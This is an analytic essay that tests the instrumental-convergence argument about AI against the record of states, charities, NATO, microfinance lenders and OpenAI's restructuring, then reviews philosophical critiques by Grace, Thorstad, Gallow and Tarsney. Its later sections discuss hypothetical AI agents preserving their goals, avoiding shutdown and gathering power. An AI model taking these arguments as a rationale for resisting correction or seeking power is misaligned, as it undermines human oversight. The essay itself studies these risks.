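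The United States probably could not have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and American planners doubted that an attack would make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could have responded by overrunning western Europe. NSC 68, a secret American policy paper from 1950, rejected a surprise attack partly because of such doubts and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. The monopoly had ended by then, but the paper suggests that moral objections and doubts about success both mattered. We can't tell whether the moral objections would have been enough to prevent an attack if American leaders had been sure of an easy victory.

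### The decline of conquest

States now take much less territory from one another than they used to. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro found in *The Internationalists* (2017) that between 1816 and 1928 an average state had about a 1.33% chance each year of losing territory to conquest, which amounts to a loss roughly once in 75 years. After 1948 the chance fell to about 0.17%, or a loss roughly once in 590 years. The political scientist Mark Zacher found in *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001) that about 80% of territorial wars before 1945 led to a transfer of territory, compared with about 30% afterwards.

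Hathaway and Shapiro credit law with much of the decline in conquest. In the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, most of the world's states renounced war as a way to settle disputes, and after the Second World War they largely stopped recognising conquests as legal. Other scholars think that nuclear weapons and American power made conquest too dangerous, or that it became unprofitable because modern wealth depends more on skills and trade than on land. The political scientist Peter Liberman disputed the economic explanation in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), noting that ruthless occupiers such as Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from industrial economies.

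Timing doesn't help much to separate these explanations, because the United Nations, nuclear weapons and American dominance all arrived within a few years of each other. The size of the territory seized may be more informative. Dan Altman, another political scientist, argued in 2020 that attempts to conquer whole countries had become rare but that states kept trying to seize small areas, often ones they hoped to take without starting a war. If states objected to conquest in principle, small seizures should have become rare too. States seem instead to take what they think they can get away with, although a norm against conquest could be one reason they can't get away with more.

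The best candidates for restraint are strong states with weak neighbours, and victors that already hold the territory. A state that doesn't invade because it expects to lose hasn't limited itself. After 1945 the United States occupied Japan and part of Germany, and it restored independence to both within a decade, although it could have held on for longer. But it kept military bases in both countries and gained two rich allies, which was probably worth more to it than ruling them.

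Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows that the norm against conquest doesn't restrain every state that is able to break it. Ukraine's supporters sent weapons and imposed sanctions, so the norm made the war more expensive for Russia but didn't prevent it.

### Would these limits last if power were cheap?

The explanations for this restraint fall into four groups: falling returns, fear of retaliation, goals that can be satisfied, and moral or legal norms. Some of these reasons would disappear if an institution could gain more power with very little effort or money and nobody could resist it.

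Most of the restraint by funds and agencies seems to come from falling returns, and this kind of restraint would disappear if extra resources were as easy to use as the first ones. If the investment manager could earn 5% above the market on any amount, a $5 billion fund would gain $250 million a year instead of $50 million, and she would have no reason to stop at $3 billion. The armed services would likewise have no reason to refuse money that came without oversight.

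A state that holds back only because it fears sanctions, bombing or a hostile alliance would also stop holding back if the balance of power no longer deterred it. Such fear probably explains much of the decline in conquest, and why many of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not. Waltz and Mearsheimer both expected this kind of caution from states.

An institution whose goal can be satisfied may stop acquiring resources or power, depending on exactly what it wants. Suppose a small country has a 1% chance of invasion each year, and an army would reduce this to 0.5%. If the army costs a lot, the country can reasonably decide that 1% is safe enough. If the army is free and carries no risk of a coup, a government that wants to be as safe as possible will raise one and keep adding soldiers as long as each reduces the risk. A government that only wants the risk to be no higher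 than 1% has no reason to raise an army at all. Bostrom's AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips is like the government that wants to be as safe as possible, because its goal is modest but its search for certainty has no limit. American demobilisation after 1945 looks more like the choice of a government satisfied with a fixed level of risk, though cost may also explain it, since Congress had to pay for every soldier it kept.

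Norms can restrain an institution even when gaining power has no downside, but only if the people who run it accept those norms for their own sake. If they obey only to avoid punishment, they would stop once they no longer feared it. The best evidence would come from leaders who held back when nobody could have stopped them. The clearest examples are small, such as the British civil servants who gave up much of their departments' work because they thought ministers should decide. Among states, Costa Rica comes closest, but its leaders have never had the chance to dominate their region with little downside.

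A norm also has to survive changes of leadership. South Africa built its bombs and later destroyed them under different leaders, and a less cautious president could reverse a policy of restraint just as quickly. Costa Rica made such a reversal harder by putting its ban on a standing army in the constitution, and every government since 1949 has kept it.

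## Do institutions keep their original goals?

Costa Rica's ban on an army has outlasted the people who wrote it, but the founding purposes of many other institutions have not outlasted their founders. This is a problem for the goal-preservation prediction that institutions will resist changes to their final goals.

An agent can judge the results of adopting a new goal only by the goal it has now. Suppose a charity that treats blindness expects to restore the sight of 10,000 people over the next decade. If it switched to treating deafness, it might help 30,000 people to hear but would restore nobody's sight. Judged by the new goal, the switch would be a great success, but the charity has to decide while it still has the old one. The argument therefore predicts that it will refuse, even if an impartial outsider would prefer the change.

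Survival usually serves an institution's goal, since a charity that restores people's sight can't do so after it closes. The two conflict when an institution can stay open only by giving up its goal. In that case, instrumental convergence usually predicts that the institution will keep its goal, even if it has to close.

Gradual change is harder to resist. If a charity's trustees each year divert a tenth of the spending that still serves its original purpose, only about 35% of the original amount is left after ten years, although nobody approved a change that large. A far-sighted agent would prevent this by comparing every proposal with the founding goal, but new trustees are more likely to compare it with what the charity did last year.

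### The March of Dimes after polio

The best-known example of an institution changing its goal is the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938 to defeat polio. It later took the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. The Foundation paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, and in April 1955 a national trial showed that the vaccine was safe and effective. Unlike Freedom to Marry and other charities that closed after they succeeded, the Foundation looked for a new goal.

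The Foundation's leaders had been preparing for years. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes a lunch in 1951 at which the Foundation's president, Basil O'Connor, compared himself to the head of General Motors waiting for his car to become obsolete. He asked Melvin Glasser, a former colleague from the Red Cross, to be "in charge of worrying" about the future. In 1954 Gallup surveyed 2,000 people for the Foundation, and researchers at Columbia University interviewed 234 leaders of its local chapters and 1,000 members of the public. The results suggested that the Foundation could move into other health problems if it kept its volunteers and chapters. O'Connor said that closing such an organisation would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

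Glasser drew up 28 criteria for the new mission. He wanted a serious problem that other national bodies were neglecting, but also one that threatened people of every region and class, so that millions would keep giving small sums. The second requirement seems to have mattered a great deal. On the day of the vaccine announcement, according to an oral history at Columbia University, O'Connor called mental health the greatest single problem facing Americans and said the Foundation might take it up. Its leaders later decided against this because little of their research applied to mental illness and they expected the shame surrounding it to put the public off. They also rejected the problems of old age, partly because O'Connor thought the chapters wouldn't be interested.

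In *Defining preventable birth defects*, Dron (2025) found similar reasoning in the Foundation's archives. Glasser told O'Connor in 1954 that people often gave out of "fantasy hope", so any new programme had to offer some promise that research would eventually solve the problem. Birth defects met that condition, but staff saw a serious drawback in having to refuse care to most of the affected children, because doctors could do little for those with mental disabilities or several malformations. The Foundation still announced the new programme in July 1958, along with work on arthritis and continued work on polio. Dron points out that birth defects were even harder to eliminate than polio, which ensured that the programme could last.

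Adopting a new goal did little harm to the old one, so the choice of a new goal is easier to explain than the decision to stay open. If the Foundation's mission was to conquer polio, continuing was worth little by the closure test. If its mission was to protect children's health, O'Connor may have been right that 3,100 working chapters were worth more together than broken up. But other charities could have used the money. By 1954, according to PBS, the Foundation received nearly half of all American donations to health charities, although tuberculosis, heart disease and cancer were bigger threats than polio. We don't know how much of that money donors would have given to those causes if the Foundation had closed.

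Its change of mission was also expensive. Donations reached a record of more than $64 million in 1954, then fell for ten years and did not return to that level until the 1980s. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for polio patients' care. O'Connor had promised to keep paying for this care, but he stopped in 1960. That year he also told chapters to send a quarter of their net campaign income to a new research fund, and committed the Foundation to supporting the construction of the Salk Institute, a research centre in California.

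This is the clearest sign that the Foundation put its future ahead of its original mission. The vaccine did nothing for people already paralysed by polio. A foundation that cared only about polio would have spent all its remaining money on them and then closed. O'Connor did pay off the hospital debt over several years, and he could reasonably argue that the Foundation couldn't afford to take on more.

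In 1964, however, the March of Dimes gave up its arthritis programme to a strengthened Arthritis Foundation, whose new president had been the March of Dimes' director of medical care. It then concentrated on birth defects, and in 1965 donations rose for the first time in a decade. Its goal has continued to broaden, and *Our mission* now gives it as the health of all mothers and babies.

David Sills, one of the Columbia researchers, published *The Volunteers* in 1957, after the vaccine had arrived but before the Foundation had a new mission. He expected the Foundation to manage goal succession because many volunteers already saw it as more than a campaign against polio. He was right that it would survive, but the change was harder than his account suggested. Many chapters still thought of themselves as part of "the Polio Foundation", and more volunteers left than the Foundation's leaders had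 expected. Sills's evidence also came from research that the Foundation had commissioned to plan its future, so he had studied its most committed supporters most closely.

Sills compared the Foundation with groups whose causes had become less relevant. The Townsend movement had campaigned for generous old-age pensions in the 1930s. After Congress created Social Security, it lost nearly all its members, and the remaining clubs turned to social evenings and selling vitamins. By contrast, the Woman's Christian Temperance Union behaved as the goal-preservation prediction implies. It kept demanding total abstinence from alcohol after the United States repealed Prohibition in 1933, although this cost it members and influence.

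### Why NATO outlived the Soviet Union

O'Connor believed that his volunteers could serve almost any cause, but much of their energy had come from fear of polio. Wallander (2000), in *Institutional Assets and Adaptability*, uses a similar distinction to explain why NATO outlived the threat it was founded to meet. She calls an asset specific if it serves one purpose and general if it serves many. She argues that states will keep an institution after its first purpose disappears if its general assets, or specific assets suited to their new problems, make it easier to adapt than to replace.

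NATO's nuclear strategy and the large forces it kept ready in West Germany were specific to the Soviet threat, and it gave up much of both. The United States cut its troops in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and NATO reduced its deployed short- and medium-range nuclear forces by 80%. Its general assets included a permanent council, a shared military command and common technical standards. It also had practices that helped governments agree. For instance, the secretary-general could circulate a proposal that passed unless a member objected, and members didn't like to be the only one objecting. In the mid-1990s the same command structure that had planned for a Soviet invasion ran a peacekeeping force in Bosnia.

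From the start, NATO's second purpose was to keep its members from fearing one another. West Germany, for example, could rearm only because its forces came under NATO's command. This purpose did not depend on the Soviet Union, so NATO changed its goals less than its critics assumed when they predicted its end.

NATO's officials wanted it to continue, but they couldn't keep it going by themselves. McCalla (1996), in *NATO's persistence after the cold war*, accepts that organisations try hard to survive but points out that NATO survives only as long as its members want it to. He therefore looks for the explanation in the wide range of issues on which those members already cooperated. Wallander's interviewees similarly said that inertia and American determination had sustained NATO until about 1993, before it had adapted much.

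Dijkstra and Debre give the officials a larger role. Senator Richard Lugar said that NATO had to go "out-of-area or out-of-business", and the American government and NATO officials worked together to find it tasks beyond its members' territory. *When NATO adapts*, a doctoral dissertation, also finds that states alone don't fully explain how the alliance changes in a crisis.

Wallander's evidence has limits. She interviewed one outside analyst and fifteen American officials who had helped adapt NATO, and officials may overstate how well their own institution works. NATO is also an unusual case, and studying it alone would make alliances seem much better at finding new goals than they are. The Warsaw Pact, its Soviet-led rival, dissolved in 1991, and The National Interest's *Is There Life After Victory?* notes that the wartime partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union outlasted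 victory by only a few months.

Even so, NATO fits the convergence argument better than the March of Dimes does, because its first goal could become urgent again. Suppose maintaining the alliance costs its members 1 unit a year, and building a new one in the middle of a crisis would cost them 50. If the chance of such a crisis is 3% a year, keeping NATO saves them an average of 1.5 units a year in rebuilding costs, which is more than they spend to maintain it. Wallander says that American leaders did worry about even a small chance of a renewed Russian threat. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO returned to defending its members' territory as its main task, and Finland and Sweden joined. Some scholars, including Mearsheimer, think that NATO's expansion helped to provoke Russia, which would mean that the search for new tasks made the original one harder.

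### How means become ends

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* that an organisation tends to become an end in itself. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which wanted to replace capitalism and had hundreds of thousands of members. A party that large can't put every decision to its members, so it appoints full-time officials. They become skilled at the work, control the party's newspapers and money, and are soon hard to replace. Huffman (1976), in *Voluntary Associations*, quotes Michels's conclusion, known as the "iron law": "Organization implies the tendency to oligarchy."

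The officials' position explains the change in the party's goals. Many of them had been manual workers and would have had to return to factory work if the party collapsed. The government had banned the party's organisations from 1878 to 1890 and could do so again. Michels thought that the leaders therefore avoided anything that might endanger the party, including the revolution it existed to bring about.

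In August 1914 the party's members of parliament voted to fund the war, after years of promising to oppose one. Fear of another ban was among their reasons, which supports Michels. But many also believed they were defending Germany against the Russian tsar, and many of their voters agreed. The vote therefore isn't clear proof that the leaders cared more about the party than about its principles.

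Robert Merton, an American sociologist, described a slower process in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A large office needs staff who apply rules reliably, so it trains and promotes people who do. They come to value the rules for their own sake, even when following them defeats their purpose. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who had applied for American citizenship. Officials ruled that he failed the requirement of five years' continuous residence because he had left the country to serve on an American expedition to Antarctica. The rule was presumably meant to test an applicant's attachment to the United States, and serving on the expedition was good evidence of attachment.

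Michels and Merton, like the convergence argument, both begin with something useful for reaching a goal. In Bostrom's account, an agent seeks such a thing only while it remains useful. The officials Michels and Merton describe still want it after it stops being useful, so an instrumental goal has become a final one. Instrumental convergence may explain why a party builds a strong organisation, but not why it would then give up socialism to protect that organisation.

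Neither process is as inevitable as the phrase "iron law" suggests. Huffman tested Sills's ideas about why members leave by surveying people who had belonged, between 1969 and 1974, to a Dallas association for people with intellectual disabilities. Departures were associated with rule by a minority and with a shift away from the original goals, but not with bureaucracy. The survey covered only one association, and people who have left a group may describe it more harshly than those who stayed.

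Hudson (1978), in *Maintaining Goals in a Mutual-Benefit Association*, describes a group that avoided control by a few insiders. Its unpaid board made the key policy decisions, and supervisors often earned less than the professionals on its staff, so its leaders had little to gain from keeping work that others could do. The group also tried to hand each of its programmes over to another organisation, and succeeded often enough that no programme became a power base.

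### How common is drift? Evidence from microfinance

Well-known cases like these can't show how often institutions drift from their goals. Microfinance institutions, which make small loans to people too poor to borrow from ordinary banks, offer a broader test because hundreds of them publish comparable figures. Many began as charities and now have to cover their costs or satisfy investors, which gives them a reason to prefer richer customers. A loan of $1,000 takes little more staff time than a loan of $100 but earns ten times as much interest.

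Critics usually cite the Mexican lender Compartamos. It began as a charity in 1990, became a company in 2000 and sold shares to the public in 2007, when its customers were paying around 100% interest a year, including tax. Compartamos replied that its profits let it reach far more poor borrowers than donations had.

Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm looked for the same trend across the industry in *Microfinance Mission Drift?* (2010), using eleven years of data on nearly 400 lenders in more than 70 countries. Their main measure was average loan size, since poorer people usually borrow less. They also checked whether lenders were shifting loans from groups to individuals, from villages to towns, or away from women.

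Mersland and Strøm found no general drift. Average loans had not grown across the industry, and lenders had not shifted towards individual or urban borrowers. But where a lender's average profit or costs rose, its loans tended to get larger. They concluded that lenders could best protect their mission by becoming more efficient, because a lender with low costs can afford to make small loans.

*Financial Performance and Outreach* (2007), by Robert Cull, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch, found signs of drift. Among 124 lenders in 49 countries, the larger ones that lent to individuals tended to serve better-off customers. The pattern was weaker among those that lent to groups. The study mostly compares different lenders, so the large ones may have served richer people from the beginning.

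Average loan size is also an imperfect measure of whom a lender helps. Suppose a lender with 1,000 loans of $100 each makes 200 loans of $1,000 to shopkeepers and uses the profit to make another 500 loans of $100. Its average loan rises from $100 to about $206, which looks like drift, although it now serves 50% more poor people. A lender can also drift while keeping its loans small, if it lends to people who could have borrowed elsewhere.

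Mersland and Strøm's data came from lenders that had paid for or agreed to an outside rating, and these may not be typical. But such lenders often want commercial funding, which should, if anything, make them more likely to drift. As a group they did not drift, which is good evidence that financial pressure doesn't always change an institution's goals, at least within a decade.

### OpenAI's change of structure

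OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has changed its structure several times but says its mission is the same. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. They said it would develop AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its 2018 charter restated the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and defined the term as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

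In the charter, OpenAI also made an unusual promise to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building such a system first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The founders had in effect written the closure test into the charter by promising to give up the race if a capable successor could serve the mission better.

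In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the limit would go to the non-profit.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, unless he came back. Helen Toner, one of the directors, reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

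Toner's reported remark is what we would expect, under the convergence argument, from someone who cared only about the mission. She and her colleagues had the legal power to act on it, but the employees could leave for a competitor and take most of the company's value with them. Many of them also owned a stake in OpenAI and were waiting for a chance to sell some of it, so their financial interests, their loyalty to Altman and their belief in the mission all gave them reason to side with him.

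In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The plan would have ended the non-profit's control. OpenAI said that it again needed more capital than it had imagined, and that investors providing this much money wanted ordinary shares. The Japanese investor SoftBank could also reduce a planned funding round from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

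In an open letter, *Not For Private Gain* (2025), former employees, academics and others argued that the non-profit's control was the main protection for OpenAI's mission, and that no amount of money could compensate the public for losing it. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received the right to appoint the company's directors and about 26% of its equity. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

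OpenAI argues in its defence that only its means have changed. A laboratory that can't afford the best computers will have little influence over how artificial general intelligence affects the world. The Foundation's shares, worth about $130 billion at the time, also made it one of the richest charities anywhere. If the mission is simply a good outcome for humanity, raising money to influence that outcome is the kind of behaviour the convergence argument predicts.

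Critics reply that the new structure gave up part of the goal. It removed the limit on investors' returns, so if the company becomes enormously profitable, much more of the money will go to investors and less to the public. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would be supervising themselves. In its tax return for 2024, OpenAI had already dropped the founders' phrase about financial return and the word "safely" from its description of the mission.

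In late 2026, a year after the restructuring, OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google to build the most capable models. It had not acted on its promise to stop competing and help a competitor. The promise covers only projects that share OpenAI's values, and OpenAI decides which ones do, so continuing to compete doesn't clearly break it. But the promise gives weak protection, because the people who decide whether it applies would lose power and money by keeping it.

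Omohundro's exception for duress does not seem to cover the change entirely. OpenAI could have remained a smaller research laboratory. It needed so much money because it wanted to stay ahead of its competitors. Whether that served the mission depends on whether the world is safer with OpenAI in the lead than with a competitor.

### Do legal protections work?

The attorneys general could negotiate with OpenAI because the law does not let a charity's directors simply abandon its purpose. Trust law is among the oldest ways for founders to make a goal harder to change. When someone leaves money in trust for a charitable purpose, the trustees must use it for that purpose. In the United States and England, a court can usually approve a different use only if the original one has become impossible or impractical, or has been achieved. The new use should stay reasonably close to the old one. Lawyers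 call this rule cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible".

The end of slavery, which divided the American Anti-Slavery Society, also gave rise to an early American case. Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861 and left $10,000 to persuade the public to end slavery. By the time the courts dealt with his will, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery. Garrison and Phillips were among the trustees and again disagreed about what to do. In 1867 a Massachusetts court directed the money towards helping former slaves. This was an orderly goal succession, decided by people who did not depend on the money for a salary.

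Trust law can be very effective at keeping an institution to its original purpose. Beryl Buck, a widow, left her fortune to help people in Marin County, near San Francisco. Her oil shares were worth about $10 million when she died in 1975 and more than $250 million a few years later. The San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked a court for permission to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. In 1986 it dropped the request and gave up the trust, and a new foundation took over the money for Marin. Buck's purpose survived, although Marin was one of the richest counties in the country and the money would probably have done more good elsewhere.

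But a shortage of money can defeat even detailed instructions. Albert Barnes set up a foundation in 1922 to teach people about art. He required that his paintings stay exactly where he had hung them, in a gallery outside Philadelphia. By the early 2000s the foundation was running out of money. Donors offered to help if the collection moved to the city centre, and in 2004 a judge allowed it. Supporters said the move protected Barnes's educational purpose and changed only the location. Opponents thought the location was part of what he wanted, and that the foundation could have raised money in other ways.

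Companies have weaker protection for their original purpose. In a Delaware public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose, not the people it is meant to benefit. Those shareholders generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed. Since 2020, a simple majority of shareholders has been enough to remove the public benefit status, down from two-thirds. A founder can add stronger terms, such as special shares with a veto over changes of purpose, but investors may pay less for a company that has them.

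States protect their goals with entrenched clauses, parts of a constitution that are especially hard or impossible to amend. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Such a clause lasts only as long as the constitution. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) and estimated that a typical one lasts only 19 years. Those that were easier to amend tended to last longer, probably because a government that can't change a rule it dislikes may replace the whole document. Entrenching a goal can therefore increase the chance that it is lost when the constitution is replaced.

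These devices work best when someone outside the institution can enforce them and the institution has enough money. Marin County had both a court and ample money, whereas the Barnes Foundation had a court but too little money. Founders' need for such devices counts against the goal-preservation prediction, because an agent like Omohundro's chess robot would defend its goal without a court forcing it to.

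An institution that stays open by dropping a mission it could still serve protects itself more, and its goals less, than the convergence argument predicts. This is probably because no single mind holds its goal. Staff, managers and suppliers all lose something if the institution closes, but if it changes its purpose they can often carry on much as before, and the only people who lose are those who cared about the original one.

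## Whether institutions are good evidence about AI

The record of institutions may be a poor guide to AI, because an AI system might hold its goal in a single mind and no institution does. Some people still think it is a good guide, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Companies pursue goals, outperform any individual at many tasks and have not destroyed humanity, which could mean that powerful AI is less dangerous than the convergence argument suggests. But companies also do a lot of harm, which could mean the reverse.

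### Grace's objection

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity and then rewrote it about companies. Grace works at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Her version runs roughly as follows:

1. Any given company is likely to pursue goals, because goal-directed behaviour is valuable.
2. Its goals will probably be disastrous for people if it pursues them far enough. Most goals give a company a reason to control everything, and nobody knows how to give it exactly the goals that people want. A company that only maximises revenue may be useful for a while and then gain enough influence to harm society openly.
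3. Companies are far more intelligent than individuals, so they could take control of the future, either suddenly or by gradually gaining power and resources.

Grace accepts that this argument points to real problems with companies, but people don't generally think that companies will end humanity. If the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion about companies, it can't establish the conclusion about AI on its own. She expects some readers to answer that companies consist of people, aren't intelligent enough, or don't act coherently enough. Any of these answers may be right, but then the argument about AI needs an extra premise that AI is different in that respect.

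Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could be nearly certain of catastrophe. If her objection succeeds, the danger can't follow from goals alone. It has to depend on some difference between AI systems and companies, and the most obvious candidate is how capable each can become.

### How powerful a company can become

A company has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one in every 4,000 people alive. Those employees only partly share the company's aims, and coordinating them takes more effort as their number grows.

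Extra people also help much more with some kinds of work than with others. A company can design an airliner, which no engineer could do alone, because it can divide the work among specialists. Chess is harder to divide. In 1999 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. A company that needed to win at chess would hire the best player it could find and play about as well as that person.

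Collecting more ideas brings diminishing returns too. Suppose people's ideas for a new strategy have an average quality of 100, and about two-thirds fall between 90 and 110. The best of 10 ideas will average about 115, the best of 100 about 125, and the best of 1,000 only about 132. The managers must also recognise the best idea. A company can't react faster than its people can read, talk and decide, which helps even slow-moving governments regulate it.

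Software has fewer of these limits. Developers can run many copies of an AI system, speed each one up or train a larger one. AI systems can also help improve the algorithms they run on, whereas a company can't redesign its employees' brains. This is the kind of premise that Grace says is missing. But the danger then depends on how far AI systems outperform people, who will have AI tools of their own. In Grace's example, an AI agent making art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist in 2022 who used the latest image generators.

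### Why governments may be a fairer comparison

If the greatest risk from AI comes from the most powerful systems, we should compare those systems with the most powerful human institutions, which are governments rather than companies. Governments have built thousands of nuclear weapons, and some have caused enormous disasters. The Chinese government's Great Leap Forward, for example, led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people around 1960. But no government has ruled the whole world or lasted for ever.

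The absence of a nuclear war since 1945 is less reassuring than it seems. If the chance of one were 1% a year, the world would have about a 45% chance of going eighty years without one. The record is consistent with a risk most people would find alarming, although a nuclear war might not kill everyone.

Companies may also look safe partly because governments restrain them. No government today would let a company keep nuclear weapons, for example. Restraints were weaker when Britain let the East India Company keep an army. The company began as a trading business in 1600, and by the early nineteenth century it had about 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India. Parliament gradually tightened its supervision of the company but took over its territories only in 1858, after a major rebellion.

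The East India Company didn't need to govern Bengal to buy cloth there, so its history supports the resource-acquisition prediction. Some of its officers also made fortunes from conquest, which fits the staff explanation. Either way, a company with an army and weak opponents behaved very differently from a modern one. This suggests that governments are a large part of why modern companies show restraint, which weakens Grace's objection. The argument's conclusion is clearly too strong for a supermarket chain, but less obviously false for armed institutions with few equals.

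### The view that misaligned agents already exist

Some writers say that powerful artificial agents with harmful goals have existed for centuries. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross called companies "slow AIs" in a 2017 talk, *Dude, You Broke the Future!* Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, argued that year that when technology executives fear a machine that pursues one goal regardless of the consequences, they are imagining something that behaves like their own companies. In *The Handover* (2023), the political theorist David Runciman described states and companies as artificial agents to which people gave up much of their control long before computers existed.

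On this view, a company is more than the people in it. Its rules and incentives remain when individuals leave, and its owners can replace a manager who puts the public's interests ahead of profit. For example, in 2006 an American judge found that the main cigarette companies had spent about fifty years deceiving the public about the dangers of smoking. The deception continued even though the executives changed. An organisation can therefore keep doing great harm even if few of its members want the harm for its own sake.

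People who accept the comparison disagree about what follows from it. Some conclude that companies are the real danger and need much tighter control. Others point out that companies helped to create most of the world's wealth, and infer that misaligned AI might be fine too. Neither conclusion follows without an argument that the differences between companies and AI don't matter. For instance, companies need workers and customers, so they have to offer people something. An AI system that needed neither would have less reason to benefit anyone.

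Companies also show the convergent behaviour only some of the time. Some fight hard to survive, while others decline slowly because their executives would rather avoid difficult decisions. Most make little effort to improve their reasoning. For example, very few let employees bet on whether a product will be ready on time, though this may give a more honest forecast than asking their managers.

A company is weak evidence about how an agent with one goal and no private life would behave, partly because an executive's interests differ from the company's. If she had a competitor's chief executive killed, her company might gain customers, but she could go to prison. Even a tobacco company's employees would refuse to carry out a plan that would kill them and their families. This fits the evidence from voluntary liquidations, in which managers' own finances helped determine whether a company closed.

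### How much can we predict without knowing an agent's goals?

Several philosophers doubt that the convergence argument predicts much even about AI. Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open serves more possible goals than shutdown does. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the goals it has, and that we learn little about those by counting the goals it might have had.

Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If we swap the two values, we get a goal that favours robbery. If we add blackmail and murder to the list and shuffle the values among all four actions, three-quarters of the resulting goals favour some crime. But this doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

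Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how we describe the options. Suppose an AI system's designers replace its off switch with a large network of harmless states where it can only count sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it, even though this is much the same as being switched off. A charity that closes could leave its archives to any of a hundred universities, but having a hundred ways to close doesn't make closing more attractive. The simple calculation that gave an institution with unknown goals a two-in-three chance of favouring survival also depends on how we describe the options.

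The objection is most convincing when we know where an agent's goals came from. We often know this for institutions because their founders wrote the goals down. For AI, its strength depends on whether training produces the goals developers intend. Thorstad expects capable models to learn enough about morality to make catastrophic goals unlikely. He may be right, but a system could understand what people value without sharing those values.

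Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random and asks what it would tend to do. If it has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. If it has more options or makes several decisions in a row, he finds three biases in its choices.

The agent tends to prefer options that leave less to chance. Suppose it can choose one of two certain outcomes or a gamble among four others. The value of the gamble is an average of four values, so it is rarely very high or very low. If the values follow a normal distribution, the gamble is best about 28% of the time and each certain outcome about 36%.

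It also tends to prefer options that lead to more choices later, just as an institution with unknown goals and nine possible programmes would probably favour staying open. Finally, it tends to keep its desires, for much the same reason a charity that treats blindness would refuse to switch to treating deafness.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. A preference for more choices can even make an agent reckless. Suppose it can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing it but otherwise gives it the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to stay safe. An option can also be unlikely even when there is a bias towards it. For example, someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but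 very unlikely to choose either.

Gallow assumes that we can't infer how much an agent values one outcome from how much it values another, but with real goals we usually can. A charity that wants to save 1,000 lives will also want to save 1,001, so money helps it achieve many of the outcomes it values. His result is therefore better evidence that the convergence argument needs assumptions about goals than that real agents don't seek resources.

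Gallow finds more support for goal preservation than for any other behaviour on Bostrom's list, but institutions seem to fit this prediction worst. The March of Dimes, for example, changed its goal to continue. This may be because institutions aren't the unified agents Gallow has in mind, in which case mission drift is weak evidence about AI. But the theory itself is also in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that a rational agent doesn't have to preserve its goals. More fundamentally, Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the leading accounts don't support dangerous convergence.

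### Why absolute power is different

Tarsney defends part of the convergence argument but also shows that its usefulness is limited. He treats an agent's power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of those outcomes, that it can bring about. He then proves that we can't use any complete ranking of situations by power to predict, for every pair, which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to prefer.

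Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has two options. It can rule out any one outcome or raise the chance of any one to 25%, and either way the other nine are equally likely. If it dreads one outcome and would be happy with any of the others, it should rule that one out, because the second option would leave about an 8% chance of it. If it wants only one outcome, it should raise the chance of that one to 25%, since the first option would give it only about an 11% chance. Neither option gives more power in general, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goal.

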